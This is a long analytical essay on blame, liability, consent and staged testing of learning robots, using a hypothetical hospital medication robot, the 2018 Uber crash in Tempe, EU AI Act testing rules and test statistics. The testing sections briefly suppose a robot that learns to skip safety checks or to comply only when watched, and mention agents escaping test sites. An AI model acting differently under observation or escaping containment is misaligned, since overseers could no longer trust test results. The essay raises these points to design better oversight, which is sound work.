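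The largest difference is that more safeguards may remain after a car breaks a rule. A car that wrongly passes a bus can still brake for a child it sees, and the child's parents or the bus driver may call out a warning. On a ward, asking the physician may be the last check before the patient swallows the drug. If one in 50 skipped checks led to a serious overdose, a robot that skipped 60 would be expected to cause 1.2 serious overdoses, compared with 0.06 serious injuries from the 60 wrongly passed buses.

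## Who answers for the harm and who agreed to the risk

Suppose the ward's robot skips a check and a patient dies of an overdose. Even if the robot follows its rules 99.99% of the time, that does not settle who should answer for her death or whether anyone had the right to expose her to the risk.

### When nobody could have known

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who had control. An operator who follows it accepts responsibility for what the machine normally does, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. The maker of a still-learning robot cannot write such a manual, because the robot's behaviour depends on what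 happens to it after delivery.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. The parents used the robot as intended, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the galloping. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

Matthias accepts that makers can predict learning machines statistically, but he does not think this helps, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. However, courts often blame people for risks that they could predict only statistically, such as a drunk driver who did not know whether he would hit anyone. If a maker knows that its robot skips one check in 100 and sells it to a hospital without saying so, the maker knows enough to be blamed. Matthias allows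 in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, though he treats this as a different point.

The gap is therefore narrower than he suggests. It remains when a maker tested the robot well, disclosed its error rate and had good reason to sell it anyway. It is also narrower for locked robots, which do not keep learning after delivery.

This problem is not entirely new either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies already produce harm for which no individual is clearly culpable, because so many people contributed to it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem with AI is either this older one or the question of whether groups can be responsible. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how people think about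 responsibility, not to the technology. The problem can still get worse, though. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, and that victims may have nobody they can reasonably be angry at.

### The zoo manager's excuse

German law punishes people for negligence if they could have foreseen a harm and failed to take due care to prevent it. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) describes two opposite ways to apply this to a robot that learns. The robot's maker could not foresee the particular accident, which suggests that nobody was negligent. But the maker could foresee that some accident would happen, which suggests that it is liable for all of them.

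They reject the first conclusion by comparing the maker to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why he should have kept it locked up. The second conclusion would drive robots off the market, since no amount of care could protect a maker from prosecution. The tiger is a poor comparison in one respect, because a loose tiger benefits nobody, whereas a driverless car may prevent more deaths than it causes.

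Gless and colleagues therefore propose a limited duty. Makers would have to use the best available knowledge to build, program and test their robots, watch closely how they learn, and react immediately to reports of harm. If a new car malfunctioned for unknown reasons and reprogramming did not help, its maker would have to withdraw it. If the maker didn't and someone died, it could be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide. On this view, a company might be blameless the first time its car passed a stopped school bus, but not if it ignored a dozen reports of this.

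### Harm that nobody is punished for

Some people will still be hurt by robots whose makers did everything required of them. Gless and colleagues would attribute this harm to "society", which accepted the remaining risk in return for the benefits. German lawyers call this permitted risk. The criminal lawyer Susanne Beck takes a similar view in Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?* She compares robots to road traffic and nuclear power, whose dangers people accept because they consider them so useful. She thinks that if society chooses to use such machines, it may have to accept accidents for which nobody is punished, but she wants clear rules on compensating victims.

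How much risk to permit depends on what the robot is for. Gless and colleagues would be stricter with toys than with driverless cars. They also think people may one day regard an accident with a robot as a normal risk of life, like a falling tree, but that robots are still too unusual for this. Using familiarity as the test is dangerous, because a company could make its robots familiar by selling many of them without making them safer.

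In *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) prefer strict licensing for self-learning robots, and compensation that does not depend on proving negligence, to punishing people merely for developing and selling them. This seems sensible, but it makes the licensing test more important. If the law will not punish a maker that passed the test, a lax test leaves victims unprotected beforehand and with no one to hold responsible afterwards.

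### Paying without blaming

Compensation does not require blame. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, considers several ways to provide it, all of which have drawbacks:

- Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the full amount from the richest of the parties at fault. Manufacturers would probably respond by preventing users from modifying their robots.
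- Under strict liability, the maker or owner pays even without fault, as the keeper of a tiger does. Keepers of tame animals usually face a milder rule, but it is hard to say when a robot counts as tame, or whether a still-learning one will stay that way.
- Insurance spreads the loss, but insurers have to be able to estimate the risk.

Insurers may charge more when they are unsure how often robots cause deaths. In an invented example, if one robot in 10,000 causes a death each year and each death costs €2 million, the premium must be at least €200 per robot. If the insurer knows only that between one and ten robots in 10,000 cause a death each year, it may charge up to €2,000. Trials can reduce this uncertainty, although Pagallo fears that strict liability discourages makers from running them.

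The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability that deals directly with learning machines. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. It treats software as a product and makes several changes that matter for robots:

- When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
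- A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that this was within its control.
- If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court must presume what she cannot prove once she has shown that it is likely.
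- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the manufacturer withheld relevant evidence that the court had ordered it to disclose.

These rules close much of the gap for a robot that learns to skip checks after delivery. But victims can still claim compensation only if the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court might decide that a robot that makes far fewer mistakes than nurses is not defective, even though one of its mistakes killed someone. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The directive therefore does not guarantee the compensation that Beck wants for permitted risks. To guarantee it, a country would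 need a compensation fund or compulsory insurance that pays even when the robot is not defective.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing when the car hit her at about 39 miles an hour and killed her.

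The NTSB's investigation, completed in 2019, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her previous movements each time the classification changed. It therefore never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

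With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the experimental system was driving. When the one-second wait began, the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 18 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 18²/(2 × 7), or about 23 metres, to stop. Full braking at that moment would have made the collision much slower, and perhaps survivable.

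According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one the previous autumn. The NTSB said that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight also contributed.

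Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

People had chosen the one-second delay, the single employee and the disabled brakes. Nobody needed to predict what a machine would learn, so this was not the gap that Matthias describes. Many people contributed to the death, and the one nearest to it was convicted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame that might otherwise reach the company.

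Public opinion may encourage companies to put a person behind the wheel. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made an error, people mostly blamed that one. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human. A company that adds a human driver may therefore reduce its share of the blame as well as the risk.

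### Passers-by as research subjects

Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. The American rules for federally funded research define a human subject as someone a researcher learns about by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Intervention can include changing the person's surroundings for research purposes. But the rules cover only investigations designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Uber was a private company developing a product, so the rules almost certainly did not protect Herzberg.

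A comparison with a trial of a new drug shows what she might have had if they did:

| Step | Typical drug trial | Uber's test in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence | Laboratory and animal studies | Simulation and track tests, with no comparable public approval |
| Independent review | An ethics committee approves the plan | No equivalent committee |
| Consent | Participants learn the risks and agree | Uber hired its test drivers but did not ask passers-by |
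| Withdrawal | Participants can leave at any time | Passers-by could only avoid the roads |
| Stopping | In many trials, an independent board watches the results | Uber watched its own; Arizona suspended its tests after the death |

After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a safety plan before testing and have independent experts review it. This would supply the missing review, but the people exposed to the risk still would not have consented to it.

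Asking every pedestrian for consent is impossible, and giving each of them a veto would end all public tests. People do not consent individually to new models of ordinary cars either. American rules allow medical researchers to test some emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, if the researchers consult the community, publish their plans and appoint an independent monitoring board. A city could require the same of a company that tests robots. However, the rules also require that the treatment might directly benefit the patient, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from crossing in front of a test car instead of an ordinary one.

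A better justification is that the test adds little to the risks she already faces. American research rules can waive consent for studies of "minimal risk", meaning no more than people ordinarily encounter in daily life, which includes traffic. But nobody knew whether Uber's test met that standard. Its cars had covered roughly three million miles, and at the usual American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, the chance of a death in that distance was about 3%. One death is therefore a warning sign but not proof that the cars were unusually dangerous, especially since people do this calculation only after someone has died. Even if a company cannot show that its robot adds little risk, it can limit that risk with attentive staff and working brakes, and Uber had cut back on both.

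Consent is easier to obtain in a hospital. Staff can ask each patient whether the robot may bring her medication, and a nurse can bring it if she refuses. Visitors who meet the robot in the corridor, much like pedestrians, have not agreed to the risk, so the hospital would need to keep it slow there even if every patient had consented.

### How safe people say a driverless car must be

If individuals cannot consent, lawmakers might at least find out what level of risk the public would accept. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some rated risks from human drivers and others rated the same risks from self-driving cars, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers then calculated how low each risk had to be for a given share of people to accept it. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against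 Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers. The table shows how many times as safe as human drivers the cars had to be for equal acceptance:

| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

In a further experiment, 273 South Korean students imagined riding in a taxi that was as safe as the average driver. On a scale of 1 to 10, their willingness to ride averaged 6.1 with a human driver and 4.6 without one. In a separate group of 120, willingness to ride in a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the result for the human driver. The experiment did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so it does not show that five times is the minimum. Lower trust, rather than fear, explained why people were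 less willing to accept the risk of the equally safe self-driving taxi.

These numbers are a poor basis for a legal standard. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept no more than one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, while the actual rate was 8.5. By that measure ordinary traffic is also unacceptable, yet people tolerate it. The samples were not representative, and the researchers did not intend regulators to use their model immediately. They also warned that the early release Kalra and Groves recommend could backfire if crashes turned the public against the cars.

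In three studies with 4,566 participants, *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) also found that people demand very high levels of safety from self-driving cars. The researchers attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, and both biases proved hard to overcome. Bonnefon explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that someone who thinks she is an excellent driver has little interest in a car that drives only slightly better than average.

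That may explain why people will not buy such a car, but it is a weaker reason to forbid others to use one. A pedestrian's safety depends on whoever is driving towards her, however well she drives herself. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. It also repeats the finding that equal safety is not enough, but relies on the earlier experiments without replicating them.

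*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) studied attitudes in 17 countries to cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver. It cautions that respondents may have expressed a general attitude to technology, and that using the cars could change their minds substantially.

### Different rules for robots and people

People may also disagree with designers about which rules a robot should follow. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 people read about a runaway train in a mine. Either a repairman or a repair robot could let the train kill four miners or divert it so that it killed one. People expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the man to, and blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the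 train than for doing nothing, even though they generally considered diverting it permissible.

A designer who programs a robot never to harm anyone may therefore find that the public blames the robot for obeying. In the story, the outcome of each choice was certain, but a real robot may be wrong about whether the four miners are in danger. If it killed someone to save them and was wrong, that death would have saved no one. Since nobody can punish the robot, the victim's family would want to know who allowed it to make that choice.

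## What a controlled-environment test would involve

Anyone who lets a robot make such choices should first see how it behaves when the physician is slow to answer or somebody has changed the label on the morphine. Testers cannot learn all of this in one place, so they usually start in a simulation, where nobody can get hurt, and move to more realistic sites as the robot passes each test.

### From the simulator to the ward

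| Site | What testers can learn | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the policy handles huge numbers of situations, including deadly ones | Anything the programmers left out or modelled wrongly |
| Laboratory | Whether the real cameras, arm and brakes can do each task | How tasks interfere with each other |
| Closed course, such as a mock ward with actors | How the robot manages whole rounds and staged emergencies | What people do when nobody has briefed them |
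| Special zone | How the robot copes with people who behave as they please | Conditions outside the zone |
| Supervised public use | How it does the actual job, and how staff adapt to it | What changes when the supervisor leaves |

Simulation is by far the fastest way to test the robot. If a medicine round takes 20 minutes, one robot completes three an hour, while 1,000 simulated copies running at ten times normal speed complete 30,000. But a simulation includes only the label conditions that someone programmed. In the laboratory, testers might find that the robot misreads a morphine label under a bright lamp. They would then add glare to the simulation and run it again, so testing goes back and forth between the two.

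At a closed test site, testers can stage events that would be cruel or dangerous on a real ward. They can fill the drug cupboard with sugar pills and have an actor pretend to stop breathing. Similarly, Japan's Fukushima Robot Test Field, which opened fully in 2020, has a mock tunnel, an industrial plant and a flooded street for testing disaster robots.

A special zone and supervised public use can overlap, since a city may require a supervisor in its zone.

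Every test site should have safeguards that limit harm even if the robot misbehaves, such as sugar pills in place of real medicine, a locked door or a motor that cannot exceed walking pace. Testers have to check these safeguards too, because test sites can fail to contain what they test, as Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure showed for software agents.

### Collecting the norms and teaching them

Testers need to find out what the ward's rules are before they can test whether a robot follows them. The method Malle and colleagues propose therefore starts by collecting norms from the people the robot will work among.

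Asking people to list norms tends to produce too few prohibitions. Participants typed an average of 1.5 fewer prohibitions than requirements for each scene. In a further study, Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of four scenes, with 14 actions for each. Half of the actions came from the earlier lists for that scene and half from the lists for other scenes. People recognised more than 90% of the scene's own requirements, but also accepted about half of those from other scenes. For prohibitions, the figures were roughly 80% and 70%. Many prohibitions probably apply in most places, so people don't associate them with a particular scene.

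A hospital should show its staff possible prohibitions as well as ask them to list some. Malle and colleagues would also consult nursing textbooks and hospital manuals and interview the people affected, but they expect the resulting list to be incomplete.

Staff then correct the list by playing a "norm-learning game" with the robot's software. For example, a teacher tells the software that it is at the front desk and the supervising nurse wants Ms. Jones to have her medication. The software proposes a series of actions. The teacher can point out that it has misjudged the situation, add a norm, such as asking the physician about pain medication, or rank one norm above another.

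Because the game is only text, the software can safely propose forbidden actions and learn that they are forbidden. It can also compare the teachers' answers and point out contradictions. If the day nurses always want it to ask about paracetamol and the night nurses never do, the hospital has to decide when it should ask before anyone can test whether it complies.

The game then moves to virtual reality. Teachers wearing headsets watch a simulated robot in hospital corridors and patients' rooms, and the robot eventually has to work out for itself where it is and what is happening. This matters because the AI models in NormAct often broke rules they knew when they failed to notice that the rules applied.

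Malle and colleagues would release the physical robot once it proves reliable and users find it trustworthy. They do not say how reliable it must be, and they acknowledge that their approach has not yet been fully tested. Going straight from virtual reality to a ward seems too big a step, since virtual reality cannot test whether the robot skids on a wet floor. A hospital could add a mock ward and supervised rounds in between. It should also keep some situations out of the game, or the later test may only show that the robot remembers the teachers' answers.

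### Marking the robot's behaviour

Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, suggests grading a robot by having several auditors watch it do a task and divide the recording into stretches. They would mark a stretch as acceptable only if it is safe and in line with people's preferences. The share of acceptable stretches for each task would go on a specification sheet that accompanies the robot, so that its user can decide what to use it for. In his illustration, one task scores 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between auditors, and another scores 0.52.

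A hospital could use a sheet like this to see that a robot is good with linen but not with medicines. But the score depends on the length of the stretches. If a robot makes one mistake in 100 minutes, it scores 99% with one-minute stretches and 90% with ten-minute ones. The score also counts a fatal dose and a rude greeting equally. Reporting a separate compliance rate for each rule would be better.

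Bharadhwaj also proposes that auditors watch the robot while it learns and change its reward function when they see unacceptable behavior. He admits that this is not yet practical, because nobody can watch for the hours or days that training takes. The method would also require different auditors for the final test, since the robot might have learned the preferences of those who trained it.

A robot that does well in tests before release may do worse later if it keeps learning. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that learning systems can lose values that their designers built in. They imagine a tax office whose software learns which returns to check for fraud. The designers can remove ethnicity, and postcodes that might reveal it, from the data, but the software may still learn a biased rule that nobody foresaw or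 can easily detect.

They therefore want designers to monitor a system for as long as people use it, and to recall and redesign it when necessary. They also recommend a series of increasingly large trials before general release, to examine people's behaviour as well as the technology. For example, a contact-tracing app for COVID-19 might work perfectly but make its users feel so safe that they stop keeping their distance.

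The same could happen on a ward. Nurses who have spent three months watching a robot ask for permission may check its deliveries less often. If they used to catch nine in ten of its mistakes and now catch five in ten, five times as many will reach patients, even though the robot makes no more mistakes than before. A hospital can notice this only if it also measures how often the nurses check.

### Zones and permits already in use

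Japan's first special zone covered the prefecture of Fukuoka and the city of Kitakyushu. Others followed in Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba. Pagallo lists the laws that the zones dealt with:

| Zone | Year | Area of law |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka | 2003 | Road traffic |
| Kansai | 2005 | Radio |
| Kyoto | 2008 | Privacy |
| Tsukuba | 2011 | Safety governance and tax |
| Sagami | 2013 | Road traffic on highways |

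These zones apply to robots whether or not they learn. They mostly removed legal obstacles to testing robots in public, and none of the laws on the list concerns medicines. A zone for a ward robot would have to address different laws and set a standard of compliance.

Since April 2023, Japan's national rules have allowed remotely operated delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour, if the operator notifies the authorities first.

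San Francisco restricted delivery robots more tightly in 2017. It allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city, limited them to 3 miles an hour, and required a person to stay within 30 feet of each one. Limits like these suit learning robots because officials can enforce them without understanding what the robot has learned.

California's staged permits apply only to vehicles on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and general use. In 2018, a company needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and had to train its test drivers and report collisions. To test without a driver, it also needed a communication link to each car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the cars may carry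 passengers.

The department can also send a company back a stage. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise could still test with a driver. A hospital authority could use the same stages for a ward robot. A nurse would follow the robot at first, then only be on call, and then the robot would go into ordinary use.

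### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act provides for tests both inside and outside regulatory sandboxes. Amendments to the Act took effect three days after their publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives every member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or with other states. Article 57 of the AI Act describes a sandbox as a controlled environment in which companies can develop, train and test AI for a limited time before selling it. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions. The authority can suspend the tests. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any harm it causes.

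Article 60 covers real-world tests of "high-risk" AI outside sandboxes. AI in a product is high-risk if it performs a safety function, or is itself the product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The main conditions are:

- The company submits a test plan, and the authority approves it.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
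- The company protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.
- The company reports serious incidents, and suspends the test if it cannot deal with them at once.

Article 61 specifies what participants must know before they consent, including the purpose and length of the test and how to withdraw. It protects a patient who takes part, but probably not a visitor who walks past the robot.

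The rules for real-world testing depend on how a robot is classified. The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to medical devices, so that article can cover a robot that qualifies as one. But a robot that only carries medicines is more likely to count as machinery, which the European Parliament and Council moved to a list of products regulated by separate laws. For these products, a new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests outside sandboxes, but a state must first adopt a framework with a compulsory test plan. The new testing provisions apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

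Article 60a repeats most of the conditions in Article 60, but omits the requirement that people can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The omission is realistic, because nobody can reverse a dose that a patient has swallowed. It also means the test plan has to prevent such harm, for example by having a nurse check every dose.

Machinery makers may have less access to sandboxes for now. The AI Act as originally passed opened them to products on this list only once the separate law had incorporated the requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission has to add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, expects that machinery makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

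The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but it excludes machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker must also enable data about safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. An outside body must assess the machine if machine learning performs a safety function. If a robot learns only which route to take, and a conventional shield prevents collisions, its maker may avoid that assessment.

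Under one of the AI Act requirements that the Commission has to carry over, makers must test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. This is especially relevant to imperfect robots, because it means European lawmakers assume that such systems will sometimes fail. The Act leaves makers to decide in advance what failure rate is acceptable, subject to assessment.

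These European rules permit real-world trials under certain conditions, but none of them requires a ward robot to go through a series of increasingly realistic sites. California, by contrast, requires a company to get a permit for each stage.

### Locking the robot or testing it again

If a robot keeps learning after the test, the results gradually stop applying to it. Suppose a full test takes six weeks and the robot updates its policy every night. The testers will have tested more than 40 versions, and the hospital will use yet another. Locking the policy solves this problem, but then the robot cannot adapt when the physician moves to another office.

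The US Food and Drug Administration offers medical-device makers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect risks and benefits. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new application. The AI Act likewise requires no new assessment for changes that the maker specified in advance and that the original assessment covered.

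The plan's usefulness depends on how specific it is. "The robot will improve its deliveries with experience" would cover almost anything, including learning to skip checks. "The robot will update its map of the corridors each night, and will discard the update if it fails any of 500 test journeys" limits what can change and provides a way to check each change.

Aviation regulators are more cautious about machines that are still learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" AI and "learning" AI as separate problems. A ward robot needs to learn new room numbers more than an airliner needs to learn in flight, but the regulators' caution is reasonable for any function that could kill someone.

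A maker might try to lock the medication rules and let the robot keep learning routes and greetings. This works if medication is controlled by a separate program from the other tasks. If one neural network controls everything, learning a faster route may also change how the robot behaves at the drug cupboard, as Waymo's update to its cars' predictions changed how they behaved around school buses.

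For a ward robot, learning in batches is probably the best compromise. The robot records its experience during the month but does not change its behaviour. The maker trains a new version elsewhere, runs it through the simulation and the mock ward, and then has it propose actions on the ward for a week while the old version stays in control. If the new version proposes taking morphine without asking, the testers see this before it controls the robot.

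The disadvantage is that the robot may repeat a known mistake for a month. The hospital could therefore make one exception and allow a task to be switched off without a full test. It should still check that nurses can take over the task, and that switching it off does not disable an alarm or another safeguard.

### A protocol for the nurse's assistant

The following protocol is for a robot that fetches and delivers medicines. Its figures are invented, and the number of rounds needed at each stage depends on how rare rule breaches must be.

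The hospital first sorts the rules by gravity and sets the pass marks before anyone sees a result:

| Gravity | Rules | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | Never deliver more than the maximum dose. Never give a patient someone else's medicine. Never push anyone hard enough to injure them. | No breaches |
| Serious | Ask the physician before taking pain medication, except in written emergencies. Stop when anyone says "stop". | For each rule, a breach rate below 1 in 1,000 and below that of the ward's nurses |
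| Minor | Be quiet in patients' rooms. Announce yourself. Leave grieving families alone. | No more complaints per 100 visits than about nurses |

The robot must also complete at least 95% of its deliveries on time, because otherwise a robot that never left its charging station would pass.

To compare the robot with nurses, the hospital logs the drug cupboard for three months before the trial. Two clinicians review each breach without knowing whether a nurse or the robot committed it, and separately count those they decide had a good enough reason. A mistake that the supervising nurse prevents still counts against the robot, because she will not always be there.

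The trial has five stages:

| Stage | Medicines | People present | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | None | Not needed |
| Mock ward | Sugar pills | Staff and actors | Written |
| Storerooms at night | None, only linen and bandages | Night staff | Written, with the right to change shifts |
| One ward, with a nurse following | Real, and the nurse checks every dose | Patients who agree, and visitors | Written for patients, signs for visitors |
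| Three wards, with a nurse on call | Real, and the robot carries only drugs with a low risk of overdose unless a nurse checks the dose | As above | As above |

Patients who refuse to take part get their medicine from a nurse. The hospital at first excludes patients who cannot consent, such as those with severe dementia. But a robot that has never dealt with confused patients may be dangerous to them. These patients should join the last stage only if their legal representatives agree and a nurse stays with the robot. If they do not join, the robot should not serve them after the trial either.

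The robot also has to move slowly enough to stop before it hits a visitor. If it travels at 1 metre per second, the nurse takes a second to press the stop button and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it covers 1.5 metres before it stops. At half that speed it covers about 0.6 metres. Even at that speed, the nurse cannot stop it in time if someone steps out directly in front of it, so the robot also needs soft edges and a limit on how hard it can push.

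The scenarios cover both ordinary rounds and difficult ones. On the mock ward, testers give two patients the same name, change the label on the morphine and mop the floor. They have the physician take 20 minutes to answer while an actor screams in pain. A hurried nurse orders the robot to skip the check, and a stranger in a white coat claims to be the physician. Some rounds must have no supervisor in sight, because the robot may have learned to ask only when someone is watching. The testers can rely on the cupboard's log for those rounds.

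The trial stops under these conditions:

- After a grave breach or an injury, every robot in the trial stops until the testers have found and corrected the cause.
- After three serious breaches in a week, the robots stop doing the task concerned.
- If a robot's log fails, it stops carrying medicines.
- If the maker changes the software, the robots go back to the simulation, unless the change only switches a task off safely.

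Any nurse or patient can stop a robot, but only the assessor can restart the trial after a grave breach. A stopped robot must roll freely when someone pushes it, so that it does not block a resuscitation team.

The health authority chooses the assessor and pays her from a fee it charges the maker, so the maker cannot replace her with someone more lenient. She writes a third of the scenarios and keeps them secret until test day. She receives the raw logs, including those of abandoned rounds, and publishes the results even if the maker withdraws.

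The robot passes or fails each task separately. It might leave the trial approved to deliver linen and antibiotics but not morphine. Its specification sheet lists the software version, the approved tasks, the types of ward and the breach rate for each rule. A children's hospital could then see that nobody has tested the robot with children.

After release, hospitals send the assessor their cupboard logs and figures on how often nurses check the robot's deliveries every month. If the rate of serious breaches exceeds the pass mark, a nurse goes back to following the robot on that task. If the physician's office moves, the hospital repeats the relevant scenarios before the robot's next round. The maker must be able to switch off a task in every hospital within an hour, so each hospital should keep enough night staff to do the medicine round without the robot and have them practise this a few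 times a year.

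## How much a controlled test can prove

The protocol for the ward robot allows it to act without asking the physician's permission on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions. Suppose the rule applies 50 times a day and the robot asks every time for a week. A robot that skips one check in 200, five times the limit, would still have a 17% chance of asking on all 350 occasions. The hospital therefore has to watch for much longer, and even then it learns only about this version of the robot under these conditions.

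### The rule of three

Suppose a robot breaks a rule with probability p each time the rule applies, and each occasion is independent of the others. The chance of n clean occasions in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The tester wants any robot with an unacceptable violation rate p to have at most a 5% chance of passing n trials. That requires e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, or pn ≥ ln 20, which is about 3. After n trials without a violation, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

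Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the robot commits one violation, the test has to be longer. With a violation rate of p, the chance of at most one violation in n trials is about e^(−pn)(1 + pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 4.74. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that means about 47,000 trials.

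| Violations allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Time on one ward | Chance that a robot with half that rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1.6 years | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 2.6 years | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3.5 years | 39% |

The last column shows that a robot twice as good as necessary will usually fail. To pass, a maker needs either a much better robot or a much longer test.

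The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the maker may stop after 30,000 trials without a violation, or continue to 47,000 if there has been one. A robot that breaks the rule at a rate of once in 10,000 trials then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

If 100 makers each submitted a robot with a rate exactly at the limit, about five of those robots would pass a test at 95% confidence. The 95% is therefore not the chance that a robot that passes is good enough.

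A trial can show whether a robot follows a rule only if the rule applies during the trial. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that control a simulated arm in household tasks. Before further training, the models avoided violations in 78–83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs they never touched the objects involved. When they did touch something, they broke a safety rule in 30–54% of runs. Similarly, a medicine round with no pain medication cannot show whether the robot asks for permission.

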